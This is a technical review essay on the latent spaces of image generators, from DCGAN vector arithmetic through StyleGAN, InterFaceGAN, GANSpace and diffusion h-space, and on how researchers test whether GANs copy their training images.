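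Linzen's simple baselines apply directly to DCGANs and would take almost no effort to run. One is to generate from the neutral-man average alone, scaled to the right length, and count how often the faces smile. Another is to add the smiling-woman average to the neutral-man average without subtracting anything, which might already give a smiling and rather masculine face. A third is to subtract the smile offset and check that smiles become rarer. Radford and colleagues report none of these, so their pictures do not show that the subtraction was necessary.

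Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared word vectors with human judgements of how similar two relations are. The vectors matched the judgements well for some kinds of relation and poorly for others, and Chen and colleagues attribute the poor matches partly to the geometry of vector spaces. Smiles, glasses and head pose could likewise be among the easy cases for vector arithmetic on faces.

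### When sums should work

Theories of word-vector arithmetic give some idea of what must be true for it to work. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved an exact condition on how often words occur together. Among other things, a quantity based on co-occurrence must be the same for every pair in the analogy, so "king" and "queen" must be related as strongly as "man" and "woman". The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table perfectly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that real word vectors have far too few dimensions for this. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply in effect that the conditions are idealised and can still explain the pattern when they hold only roughly.

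A simpler account came from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

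$$\log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} = \sum_{k} \log P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$. Switching "feminine" from no to yes changes only one term, by the same amount for a king as for a commoner, so the analogy holds exactly. It still largely held after adding noise and removing most words from the vocabulary, and even after removing the pairs that make up the analogy, such as "king" with "queen".

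*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a similar explanation for larger language models, in which a vector behaves like a sum of parts, one for each item in its position. In a test on short number sequences, the vector for 217 minus the vector for 310 plus the vector for 350 gave 257 as the nearest answer, and sums of this kind were right 99.2% of the time.

No table of co-occurrences lies behind a DCGAN, but its first layer gives a reason to expect some additivity. That layer multiplies the latent vector by a matrix $W$, and for averages $a$, $b$ and $c$,

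$$W(a - b + c) = Wa - Wb + Wc$$

Batch normalisation preserves the relation once its averages are fixed after training, because it only rescales and shifts each number, and the weights 1, −1 and 1 add up to 1. So before ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, the smile offset makes the same change to the first layer's output for every face. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) uses the same fact to find meaningful directions from a generator's first-layer weights alone. The later layers can turn that identical change into a smile on one face and something else on another, so the arithmetic tests whether its effect is consistent across faces.

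Several 2026 papers distinguish kinds of linearity that are often grouped together as "structure". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly even when no consistent direction changes one into the other. White's classifier scores therefore don't show that adding and subtracting latent vectors works. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a network that recognises unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts must represent each concept as a separate additive part, at right angles to the others. Its theory covers networks that turn images into vectors, whereas a generator turns vectors into images.

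*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) has the most relevant result for the turn vector. It measured where attributes with several ordered levels lie inside text-to-image diffusion models, and found the middle levels far from the straight line between the two extremes. Typically more than 0.7 of the displacement was off the line, on a scale where 1 means entirely sideways. Head pose is also an ordered attribute, and a DCGAN could turn a head convincingly along a straight line even if most of its forward-facing faces lie elsewhere. Averaging the latent vectors of many such faces, and checking whether the result falls midway between the left and right averages, would show whether pose is linear in its latent space.

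## Did later studies measure the same structure?

In the path and arithmetic experiments, Radford and colleagues changed only the generator's input, and a person judged the output. They also ran one experiment inside the generator, trying to stop it from drawing windows.

1. They generated 150 bedrooms and drew boxes by hand around the windows, 52 boxes in all.
2. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature map a weight, to predict from one layer's feature maps whether a position lay inside a window box.
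3. They switched off every map with a weight above zero, 200 in total, at all positions.
4. They generated new bedrooms with and without those maps.

The altered generator mostly stopped drawing windows and replaced them with other objects. The rooms kept roughly the same layout, though the pictures got worse.

Radford and colleagues removed 200 maps from what they call the generator's "second highest" layer. Elsewhere in the paper, the highest features are those next to the latent vector, so this was probably the 8 by 8 layer, which has 512 maps, and they removed about 39% of them. If it was the 16 by 16 layer, they removed 78%. Either way, they removed a large part of the layer, and they report no control that removed 200 maps at random. They also didn't count the remaining windows. Their regression finds maps that correlate with windows, which may include maps for curtains or bright walls.

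### From correlation to cause

In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea quantitatively. They used Progressive GANs, introduced in 2017, that were trained on LSUN scenes such as bedrooms, churches and conference rooms. In these networks, as in a DCGAN, the latent vector enters only at the first layer.

They began by looking for feature maps, which they call units, that match kinds of object. They enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and marked the positions where its value exceeded a threshold. A separate network labelled every pixel of the generated image as bed, window, wall and so on. The score for unit $u$ and object class $c$ is the overlap between the two areas:

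$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\text{area where } u \text{ is active and } c \text{ is visible}}{\text{area where } u \text{ is active or } c \text{ is visible}}$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables that differed in colour, material and viewpoint, and 31 of the 512 units in its layer matched tables or parts of tables. Scores as low as 0.05 could count as a match, so Bau and colleagues checked the labels with people. For 201 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, at least half of the human descriptions used the same word. The automatic method labelled 154 of those units with high confidence, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels.

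Almost no units in the output of the first convolutional layer matched objects. Object matches were common in layers 4 to 7 of 14, and units in later layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

To test for cause, they forced a set of units $U$ to zero in one copy of an image, giving $x_a$, and to a high value in another, giving $x_i$. The causal effect on class $c$ is the difference in how much of the class appears:

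$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the class. An optimiser searched for the units with the largest effect. Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from 1,000 conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms, about as hard as chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes they shrank or turned into similar objects, such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned a pattern in its data, since building codes require bedrooms to have windows. The 2015 experiment removed most windows from bedrooms, but it switched off ten times as many maps in a different network, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a DCGAN's windows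 may not depend on a small, separate set of maps.

The same method could add objects. Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a single position in images of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but not in the sky or on trees. The change was identical each time, so later layers must have amplified it in some places and suppressed it in others.

"GAN Dissection" reports that a person took about ten minutes to identify 20 units that caused visible flaws. On images that strongly activated these units, switching them off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for images with the random units switched off.

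This test would be harder to run on a 2015 generator, because the labelling network makes mistakes on unrealistic pictures. It mistakenly detected sky and buildings in bedrooms generated by an older GAN.

### Smoothness as a number

Radford and colleagues judged their paths by eye, and for three years so did nearly everyone else. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, and two scores for latent spaces. Perceptual path length measures how quickly the picture changes along an arc between two random latent vectors:

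$$\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(z(t)),\, G(z(t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

Here $t$ is a random point on the arc, $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, and the average is taken over 100,000 samples. The distance $d$ compares the features that a recognition network computes for the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Because $d$ grows with the square of the difference, the score is the average squared speed of change.

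Squaring makes the score sensitive to sudden jumps. Suppose the total change along a path has size 1. If the change happens evenly, the squared speed is 1 throughout, so the score is 1. If it all happens in one tenth of the path, the speed there is 10 and its square is 100, which averages to 10 over the whole path. A generator that jumped between memorised photographs would therefore tend to score badly. However, because zero is the best possible score, and a generator that always drew the same face would achieve it, path length needs to be read alongside a measure of variety.

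The other score, linear separability, measures how well a flat boundary in latent space divides faces with an attribute from faces without it. Karras and colleagues trained classifiers for CelebA's 40 attributes, labelled 200,000 generated faces for each, and discarded the half with the least certain labels. They then fitted a flat boundary to the latent vectors and computed $H(Y_i|X_i)$, the uncertainty about label $Y_i$ that remains once the side of the boundary, $X_i$, is known. The score is

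$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1. A score of 10.78 corresponds to an average uncertainty of about 0.06 per attribute, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. The score makes latent spaces look more orderly than they are, because it excludes ambiguous faces and because rare attributes such as baldness leave little uncertainty anyway.

### Why StyleGAN added a second latent space

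A fixed prior makes it hard to give every attribute its own straight direction. Karras and colleagues illustrate this with a training set that contains no long-haired men. If masculinity and hair length had independent directions, sampling from the prior would keep producing long-haired men and the discriminator would reject them. The generator has to curve its mapping so that no part of the latent space produces this combination, and the effect of moving in the hair direction then depends on the starting point. The argument applies equally to a DCGAN's uniform prior.

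StyleGAN uses a small network of eight fully connected layers to convert the latent vector into another list of 512 numbers, $w$, which controls the scale and offset of the feature maps at every layer of the generator. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed in advance, so its space can have a gap where a combination of features missing from the training data would be.

| Generator, trained on FFHQ faces | Space measured | FID | Path length | Separability |
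|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Input | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Input | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Intermediate | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Input | 5.06 | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based with mapping network | Intermediate | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

Lower is better in every column. When a mapping network was added to a traditional generator, the input space scored far worse, but the new intermediate space scored better than the original input space, and image quality improved. The input space can evidently be very tangled without harming the images, so good samples are weak evidence of an orderly latent space.

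The intermediate space alone does not explain the shorter paths. An early version of StyleGAN had a path length of 446.2 in that space, longer than the traditional generator's 412.0, although its separability had already improved to 3.61. Path length fell to 200.5 only when Karras and colleagues added random noise at each layer, which supplies details such as the exact placement of hairs. Path lengths also rose slowly in later training while FID kept improving, so realism can improve while smoothness gets worse.

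### Finding directions with labels

White computed attribute vectors from the average codes of labelled photographs, which requires an encoder. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, labelled the generator's own images instead, so they did not need one.

1. They drew 500,000 random latent vectors and generated a face from each.
2. A classifier trained on CelebA scored every face for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose.
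3. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
4. They fitted a flat boundary to the latent vectors of 70% of those faces and kept the other 30% for testing.
5. The direction at right angles to the boundary, $n$, became the attribute direction. To edit a face, they generated an image from $z + \alpha n$ and used $\alpha$ to set the strength.

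In a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces, every boundary correctly classified more than 95% of the test faces, which were the clearest cases. Accuracy was above 75% on the 480,000 faces outside the two extremes. Some of the errors there may come from the classifier that labeled the faces, since it has to label middle-aged faces as either young or old.

Shen and colleagues also worked out what entanglement, the tendency of one edit to change several attributes, looks like in a latent space. Assume that attribute $i$ has a score $s_i = \lambda_i\, n_i \cdot z$, where $n_i$ has length 1 and $z$ comes from a Gaussian prior. Then

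$$\text{corr}(s_i, s_j) = n_i \cdot n_j$$

The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If age and glasses have a correlation of 0.4 in the training photographs, a generator that learns the data well enough to reproduce that correlation must entangle the two directions, placing them about 66 degrees apart instead of 90.

Their measurements agree with this account. Gender, age and glasses were strongly correlated with one another in the real photographs, in the generated faces and in the angles between boundaries, whereas pose and smile were almost independent of the rest. Moving a face towards "old" also tended to make it male. Adding glasses raised the age score a lot, but ageing a face barely affected the glasses score.

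Shen and colleagues reduced the side effects by subtracting the overlap:

$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Moving along $n_1'$ leaves the position along $n_2$ unchanged, because $n_1' \cdot n_2 = 0$. White did the equivalent by balancing the photographs. Both methods need labels. Adding glasses while holding age and gender fixed still blended one person's hair into the background. In StyleGAN's intermediate space, nearly all the boundaries were already at right angles, yet age and glasses still changed together in the pictures, so right angles evidently don't guarantee that attributes change separately.

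### Finding directions without labels

GANSpace, a 2020 method from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, uses no labels. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of points varies most. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how GANSpace applies this analysis to the network's intermediate representations. Applying it to the latent vectors would not help, because the prior gives them the same variance in every direction. The program passes many random vectors through the early part of the network, computes the main components of the results, and offers each one as a slider. A person then moves the sliders and names what changes, such as expression, age or hairstyle.

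Principal components are always at right angles to one another, but one component can still combine several attributes. Suppose age and glasses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4. The strongest component is their sum, which holds 70% of the combined variance, so moving its slider would add both years and glasses. Li and colleagues list other drawbacks of using one set of components for the whole space: a combination of slider positions may lie far from anything the model normally produces, and the components may miss how the space curves locally. Their tool computes separate components for each neighbourhood of the space.

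With labels, researchers can define what a direction should change and measure how often it does, while GANSpace can find changes that nobody thought to label. The best evidence on how well people understand these unlabelled directions comes from a study of latent geometry.

### A few directions do most of the work

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how strongly a small step in each direction changes the image. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in the latent vector to changes in the image's perceptual features. The squared size of the change after a small step $\delta$ is approximately

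$$\delta^{T} H \delta, \qquad H = J^{T} J$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the squared rate at which the image changes along it. Wang and Ponce computed $H$ at 100 to 1,000 random points in several GANs and counted how many directions accounted for nearly all of the sum of the eigenvalues.

| Model | Numbers in the latent vector | Directions holding 99% of the total | Directions holding 99.99% |
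|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, clothing | 120 | 17 | 65 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 325 |
| StyleGAN, faces, input space | 512 | 12 | 52 |
| StyleGAN, faces, intermediate space | 512 | 124 | 480 |
| WaveGAN, piano recordings | 100 | 17 | 74 |

In the DCGAN, 17 directions account for 99% of the total and the other 103 account for 1%. A step along a typical direction among the 103 changes the picture about 1/24 as much as the same step along one of the 17.

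This pattern is hard to see along random paths. A random direction is a mixture of all the eigenvectors, so it changes the image at close to the average rate. Wang and Ponce showed that the variance of the rate across random directions is $2/(n+2)$ of the variance among the eigenvalues, where $n$ is the number of latent dimensions. With 100 dimensions that is about 2%, so paths between random points, like those in the 2015 paper, would all change the image at similar rates.

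Wang and Ponce also tested whether the directions that change the image most at one point in latent space also do so at other points. They took the eigenvectors from one point, measured the rates of change along them at a second point, and correlated those rates with the second point's own eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.92 for the DCGAN, between 0.62 and 0.73 in StyleGAN's input spaces, and 0.87 to 0.90 in its intermediate spaces. Latent arithmetic requires this consistency, but consistency alone isn't enough, because a direction could change two images by the same amount in quite different ways.

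When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, the eigenvalues became more even, so training produced much of the imbalance. The consistency across points sometimes remained after shuffling, which suggests that some of it comes from the architecture.

Wang and Ponce then showed image changes from four larger GANs to 185 people. The share who noticed a change was 93.5% along the strongest directions, 89.8% along random directions outside the top 15, and 48.5% along the weakest, although the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times smaller. People rated changes along the strongest directions as slightly more consistent from image to image than changes along the random ones (6.72 against 6.42 out of 9), but found them no easier to describe. They note that GANSpace's components roughly correspond to these strong directions, so people may find those components hard to name as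 well.

The weak directions also make attribute vectors harder to compare. If a smile vector is given an extra component that hardly changes the image, its direction changes but the smile stays almost the same. Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can therefore have nearly the same effect, so a low similarity between smile vectors from women and men would not rule out a shared smile.

### What holds for the 2015 network

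Wang and Ponce tested a different DCGAN from the original, with 120 inputs from a Gaussian prior and an output of 64 by 64 pixel images of clothing. Every GAN they tested had lopsided geometry, including WaveGAN, an audio network with a DCGAN-like design and 100 inputs, so the original bedroom generator very probably has it too. The exact number of directions could differ, and it also depends on how distance is measured. WaveGAN's count fell from 17 to 2 when they compared spectrograms instead of raw sound waves. Someone could check this for the bedroom generator using its recovered weights.

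The Progressive GAN results are the next best guide to DCGANs, since in both models the latent vector enters only at the first layer. They make it plausible that a DCGAN has attribute directions and units tied to objects, though Progressive GANs are deeper, have a 512-dimensional latent vector and train differently. The right angles between attribute directions and the shorter paths were found in StyleGAN, whose designers added parts that promote them.

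InfoGAN, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, built structure in more directly. Its input has two parts: ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$. A third network tries to recover the code from the finished image, and the generator's loss falls when it succeeds, so the generator has to give the code a visible effect. In information terms, training adds a reward for the mutual information between code and image:

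$$\min_G \max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda\, I\big(c;\, G(z,c)\big)$$

InfoGAN adds a loss term that encourages the generator to make images from which part of its input, called the code, can be recovered. For handwritten digits, the code had one variable with ten possible values and two continuous variables. After training without labels, the ten values matched the ten digit types with about 5% error, and the continuous variables controlled slant and stroke width. An ordinary GAN lacks this term, so its loss doesn't stop the generator from ignoring the code or spreading a digit's type over many coordinates.

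Even so, no unlabelled objective can guarantee that a model will separate the factors a person cares about. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A simple case shows why. Suppose one Gaussian input, $z_1$, controls age and another, $z_2$, controls glasses. Now rotate the inputs by 45 degrees:

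$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotated inputs follow the same Gaussian prior, so a generator that undoes the rotation before producing an image yields the same distribution of faces. Each rotated input affects both age and glasses, but a discriminator that receives only images can't distinguish this generator from the original.

Rotation keeps straight directions straight, so it would only mix the coordinates. With the DCGAN's uniform prior, converting each coordinate to a Gaussian value, rotating, and converting back also preserves the prior, but it bends straight lines. The adversarial loss therefore does not favor straight attribute directions over curved ones. If a DCGAN's directions are straight, the cause must be its layers, such as the matrix multiplication at the input, and the way training adjusts them.

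Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, mostly relatives of the variational autoencoder, on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. A good smile vector in one trained DCGAN may likewise be weak evidence that another will have one.

### From GANs to diffusion models

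Diffusion models produce better pictures than GANs, but their latent spaces seem harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many denoising steps, since a GAN generates an image directly from one vector. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) notes that images from leading models often change abruptly during interpolation. It treats the diffusion latent space as a set of distinct phases, like ice and water, and locates the boundaries where the output's statistics change suddenly. These sharp transitions, like those between classes of handwritten digits, need not be a sign of memorisation.

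Researchers have found more orderly structure in h-space, a layer in the middle of the denoising network. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, studied it in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The layer's raw activations depend heavily on the denoising step, so they used a variant of the model that predicts the finished image in one step and recorded a vector for each text prompt. They compared neutral prompts such as "a doctor" with "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The neutral prompts for chefs, construction workers and police officers lay closer to the male versions, while teachers were more balanced. Text prompts replace the labelled faces used in InterFaceGAN, so the network did not develop this structure without language.

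In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) transferred GAN directions to a diffusion model. They used StyleSpace, the set of individual channel controls in StyleGAN2, where a single channel often changes one local feature.

1. An encoder finds the StyleGAN2 code for a real photograph, and the generator makes a reconstruction and an edited copy that differs in one channel.
2. The program adds the same noise to the photograph and both copies, and records the h-space activations for each.
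3. The difference between the two copies gives the direction of the edit. The program transfers it to the position of the real photograph, so that errors in the reconstruction don't become part of the edit.
4. A small network learns to predict this direction from the channel change, the denoising step and the photograph's own activations.

During editing, the method moves the activations along an arc to keep their length constant, for much the same reason that White used arcs in a DCGAN. On FFHQ faces, it reached an FID of 26.78, against 52.64 for the best competing method, and a disentanglement score of 0.76 against 0.61 (higher is better). The diffusion model supplied the image quality, but the directions still came from StyleGAN2, and a vision-language model discarded the channels with no clear meaning.

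The simpler 2015 method is also still used. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built an interface for StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL, described in *PolyGandr*, in which a user picks two contrasting groups of images and the program adds the difference between their average vectors to a new image. They describe this as a fast approximation that may hold in one region of a latent space and fail in another, and they let users adjust the examples when it fails.

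## Does the generator copy its training images?

Radford and colleagues never searched for copies, but they took two precautions against copying in their bedroom experiment. They removed near-duplicate photographs before training, and they showed samples from a generator that had trained on each photograph only once.

In a single pass, each photograph is used in one discriminator update, along with 127 others, and each update is small. Radford and colleagues wrote that a generator could still memorise photographs in theory, but they thought it unlikely and knew of no experiment where this had happened. The samples after one pass showed recognisable bedrooms, so the generator could learn what a room looks like without repeated training on the same pictures. This argument covers only the single-pass generator. The later samples came after five passes, and the paper has no single-pass samples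 of faces, for which the collection was almost nine times smaller than for bedrooms.

Repeated photographs are a risk because the discriminator gets many chances to learn them. To find them, Radford and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reduce 32 by 32 pixel versions of the bedrooms to 128 numbers each, then recorded only whether each number was on or off. They treated pictures with the same on-off pattern as near-duplicates and removed about 275,000, roughly 9% of the collection. After looking through the matches, they estimated that fewer than 1 in 100 were wrong. They also took the large number of removals as a sign that the method missed little, but a filter can remove many duplicates and still miss many others.

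### Why nearest-neighbour search misses copies

The usual check for copying is to show generated images next to the closest training images. Closeness is normally measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. Radford and colleagues object that small changes to an image can easily make this check fail, a point they take from Theis and colleagues.

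A row of eight pixels across a venetian blind might alternate between black (0) and white (1): 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A generator that copies the blind but shifts it one pixel to the left produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. All eight pixels now differ by 1, so the squared distance between the copy and the original is 8. If the training set also contains a plain grey wall, with the value 0.5 everywhere, its squared distance from the copy is 8 × 0.25 = 2. A search for the training image with the smallest squared distance would therefore return the grey wall, and the copied blind would be mistaken for a new image.

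Theis and colleagues showed the same effect on real photographs. They cut the top-left 28 by 28 pixels out of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and looked for each shifted picture's nearest neighbour among the original crops. In the examples they printed, a two-pixel shift was enough to make the nearest neighbour a different photograph, although the shifted picture looked almost the same. They noted that this becomes more likely as the dataset grows, and the bedroom collection is 60 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

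Comparing images by perceptual features helps find shifted copies of training photographs. It would still miss a generator that overfits without copying, such as one that can produce only a small fraction of all plausible rooms, because no training photograph would be close to its images.

Pixel distance can also flag images that are not copies. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found that even with a strict cutoff on CIFAR-10, nearly all the images flagged as copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but about as close to many other skies. A real copy was slightly further from its original (0.07), but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. They therefore counted an image as a copy only when its nearest training image was unusually close compared with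 the average distance to the 50 nearest.

### How much the weights could store

The bedroom generator has about 18.9 million weights, which take up 75 megabytes at four bytes each. The three million training photographs, at 12,288 bytes each, take up about 37 gigabytes, nearly 500 times as much. The generator therefore has about six weights, or 25 bytes, per photograph, which is too little for any compression method to store a recognisable copy of every room.

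The comparison rules out copying the whole bedroom collection, but not part of it. The weights could hold about 6,000 uncompressed bedroom images, and many more if the network compresses them. A generator that only reproduced 6,000 stored images would still fill a page with varied samples. Fifty thousand handwritten digits take up only 39 megabytes, so a generator of this size could store them all.

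A model can copy its training images even when it has few parameters per image. Nasr and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce 109 of its training images. The version they tested had 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, or between five and six parameters per image, about the same as the bedroom generator.

### Searching for real photographs in the latent space

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, turned the search around. Instead of looking for a generated image among the training photographs, they took a real photograph $y$ and looked for the latent vector whose image comes closest to it:

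$$z^*(y) = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - y\|^2$$

An optimiser starts from a random latent vector and adjusts it, usually for about 50 steps, to bring the generator's output closer to a given photograph while the generator's weights stay fixed. The remaining error measures how well the generator can produce that photograph. A generator that copies should rebuild its training photographs much better than held-out ones, while one that has learned faces in general should do about equally well on both.

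Webster and colleagues compared the two groups' median errors and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the groups' cumulative error distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. The researchers treated a p-value below 1% as overfitting.

One study trained DCGANs on 26,000 pictures of celebrity faces, 70,000 of bedrooms and 70,000 of towers, as well as on digits. For comparison, it also trained GLO, a generator that learns to reproduce its training images without a discriminator.

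| Generator | Median error, training images | Median error, held-out images | Median error, its own images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.0037 | 0.94 |
| DCGAN, digits | 0.0300 | 0.0275 | 0.0069 | 0.24 |
| DCGAN, towers | 0.0796 | 0.0807 | 0.0149 | 0.07 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.0706 | 0.0710 | 0.0703 | 0.37 |
| GLO, 128 faces | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
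| GLO, 8,192 faces | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | below 0.001 |
| GLO, 26,000 faces | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 | 0.21 |

The face result is good evidence against widespread copying. The DCGAN rebuilt training faces and held-out faces about equally badly. The search rebuilt the generator's own faces with an error 13 times smaller, so if the generator had stored most of its training faces, the search should have found them. On digits, the held-out images had a lower error than the training images.

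The test can detect copying in GLO. When GLO was trained on 128 faces, its error was 33 times larger on held-out faces than on training faces. The gap shrank as the training set grew, and at 26,000 faces the test no longer detected it. However, copying is easy to detect in GLO because its training minimises the same pixel error that the test measures.

The bedroom result is very little evidence about copying because the search failed. When the target is one of the generator's own images, an exact solution exists, so a successful search would bring the error close to zero. The error was 0.0703, about the same as for real photographs, which contradicts the paper's claim that every network could reproduce its own images. Webster and colleagues do acknowledge mixed success on complex scenes, and suggest that the search gets stuck in poor local solutions. The towers are a better guide to how a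 DCGAN treats scenes, because the search at least partly worked there. Their p-value of 0.07 is the lowest of any DCGAN but is still above the paper's threshold.

The method can't detect occasional copying. The median barely changes if a generator copies 1% of its photographs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more sensitive, but with 2,000 photographs in each group, the two distributions have to differ by about five percentage points before the p-value falls below 1%. The search can also miss a stored photograph that is slightly shifted, because pixel distance would count it as a poor reconstruction of the original.

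### Copying on small datasets

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, showed that GANs copy their training images when trained on few of them, even without any change to the training procedure. They trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, a large GAN from 2018, from scratch on random subsets of three image collections, at 128 by 128 pixels.

| Collection | Sizes of the subsets |
|---|---|
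| Celebrity faces | 200 to 8,000 |
| Bedrooms | 200 to 10,000 (BigGAN) or 30,000 (StyleGAN2) |
| Flowers | 1,000 to 8,189 |

For each trained generator, Feng and colleagues drew 1,024 images and found the nearest training image by Euclidean distance. They counted an image as a copy if the distance was below 8,000, the loosest cutoff that still agreed with what people regard as a copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this allows a typical difference of about 36 per value. They chose pixel distance deliberately. It misses shifted copies, which would seriously weaken a claim that a generator doesn't copy, but they wanted to show that generators do copy, and missed copies only make their estimate too low.

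On the smallest subsets, many of the generated images were almost exact copies, and the share fell steadily as the subsets grew. The clearest percentages are for the subset of 1,000 flowers, where 89.75% of BigGAN's images and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies, according to the paper's supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* These figures use a looser cutoff of 10,000, so they probably include some images that a person would not call copies. The supplement also reports matches based on the features of a recognition network. A human rater rejected 60% of those matches for BigGAN and 94% for StyleGAN2, so pixel distance was the more reliable detector on these images.

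Feng and colleagues describe the fall in copying as exponential in both the size and the complexity of the dataset. They measure complexity by intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Their formulas make copying exponential only in complexity. If $m$ is the complexity, $N$ the number of images and $P$ the share of copies, they fit

$$P = a^{\,bm - c}, \qquad N = N_0\, e^{\beta m}$$

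with $a$ just below 1. Solving the second formula for $m$ and substituting it into the first gives

$$P = a^{-c}\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{(b/\beta)\ln a}$$

which is a power of $N$. The measurements behind the second formula support this, since each doubling of the flower subset added about 2.7 to its complexity. The difference matters for large datasets. Suppose that going from 1,000 to 2,000 images halves the copying. Under a power law, 16,000 images would cut it to a sixteenth of its original level. Under an exponential law, they would cut it to about 1/33,000.

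Nine people rated the quality of each of 100 images per generator. In three of the six combinations of GAN and image collection, the ratings followed a U shape as the training set grew, and the other three showed half of the U. The smallest datasets gave good images because the generator was copying good photographs. Medium-sized datasets gave worse images because the generator had too many to memorise and too few to learn from. Quality rose again as the datasets grew larger. Good images from a small dataset are therefore a reason to suspect copying.

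The supplement reports an exception on MNIST, where both GANs produced exact copies even when they trained on the full dataset, and the share of copies hardly fell as the data grew. It attributes this to the simplicity of the digits, whose complexity is about the same as that of 200 celebrity faces. The measurement may also have counted some new digits as copies, since many people write a 1 in nearly the same way and a newly written digit could fall within the cutoff of an old one. Counting how many held-out real digits fall within it would test this. A DCGAN's digits can't all have been copies, since storing 10 million of them halved the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

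In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) measured how close generated images were to the nearest training image, did the same for held-out real photographs, and compared the two sets of distances with a rank test. A generator that has learned the distribution should produce images no closer to its training images than new photographs are. BigGAN's CIFAR-10 images were closer. CIFAR-10's own test set contains many near-duplicates of its training images, so copied images might not stand out as unusually close. Bai and colleagues therefore used a newer collection from which its makers had removed near-duplicates by hand.

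Bai and colleagues compared three GANs and found that the more complex ones made better images but stayed closer to their training data. A BigGAN with data augmentation, which alters the images during training to stop the discriminator from overfitting, memorised the most. The researchers proposed ignoring any generated image that is already very close to a training image when updating the generator. With a well-chosen cutoff for closeness, this reduced memorisation without harming FID, though it could double the training time.

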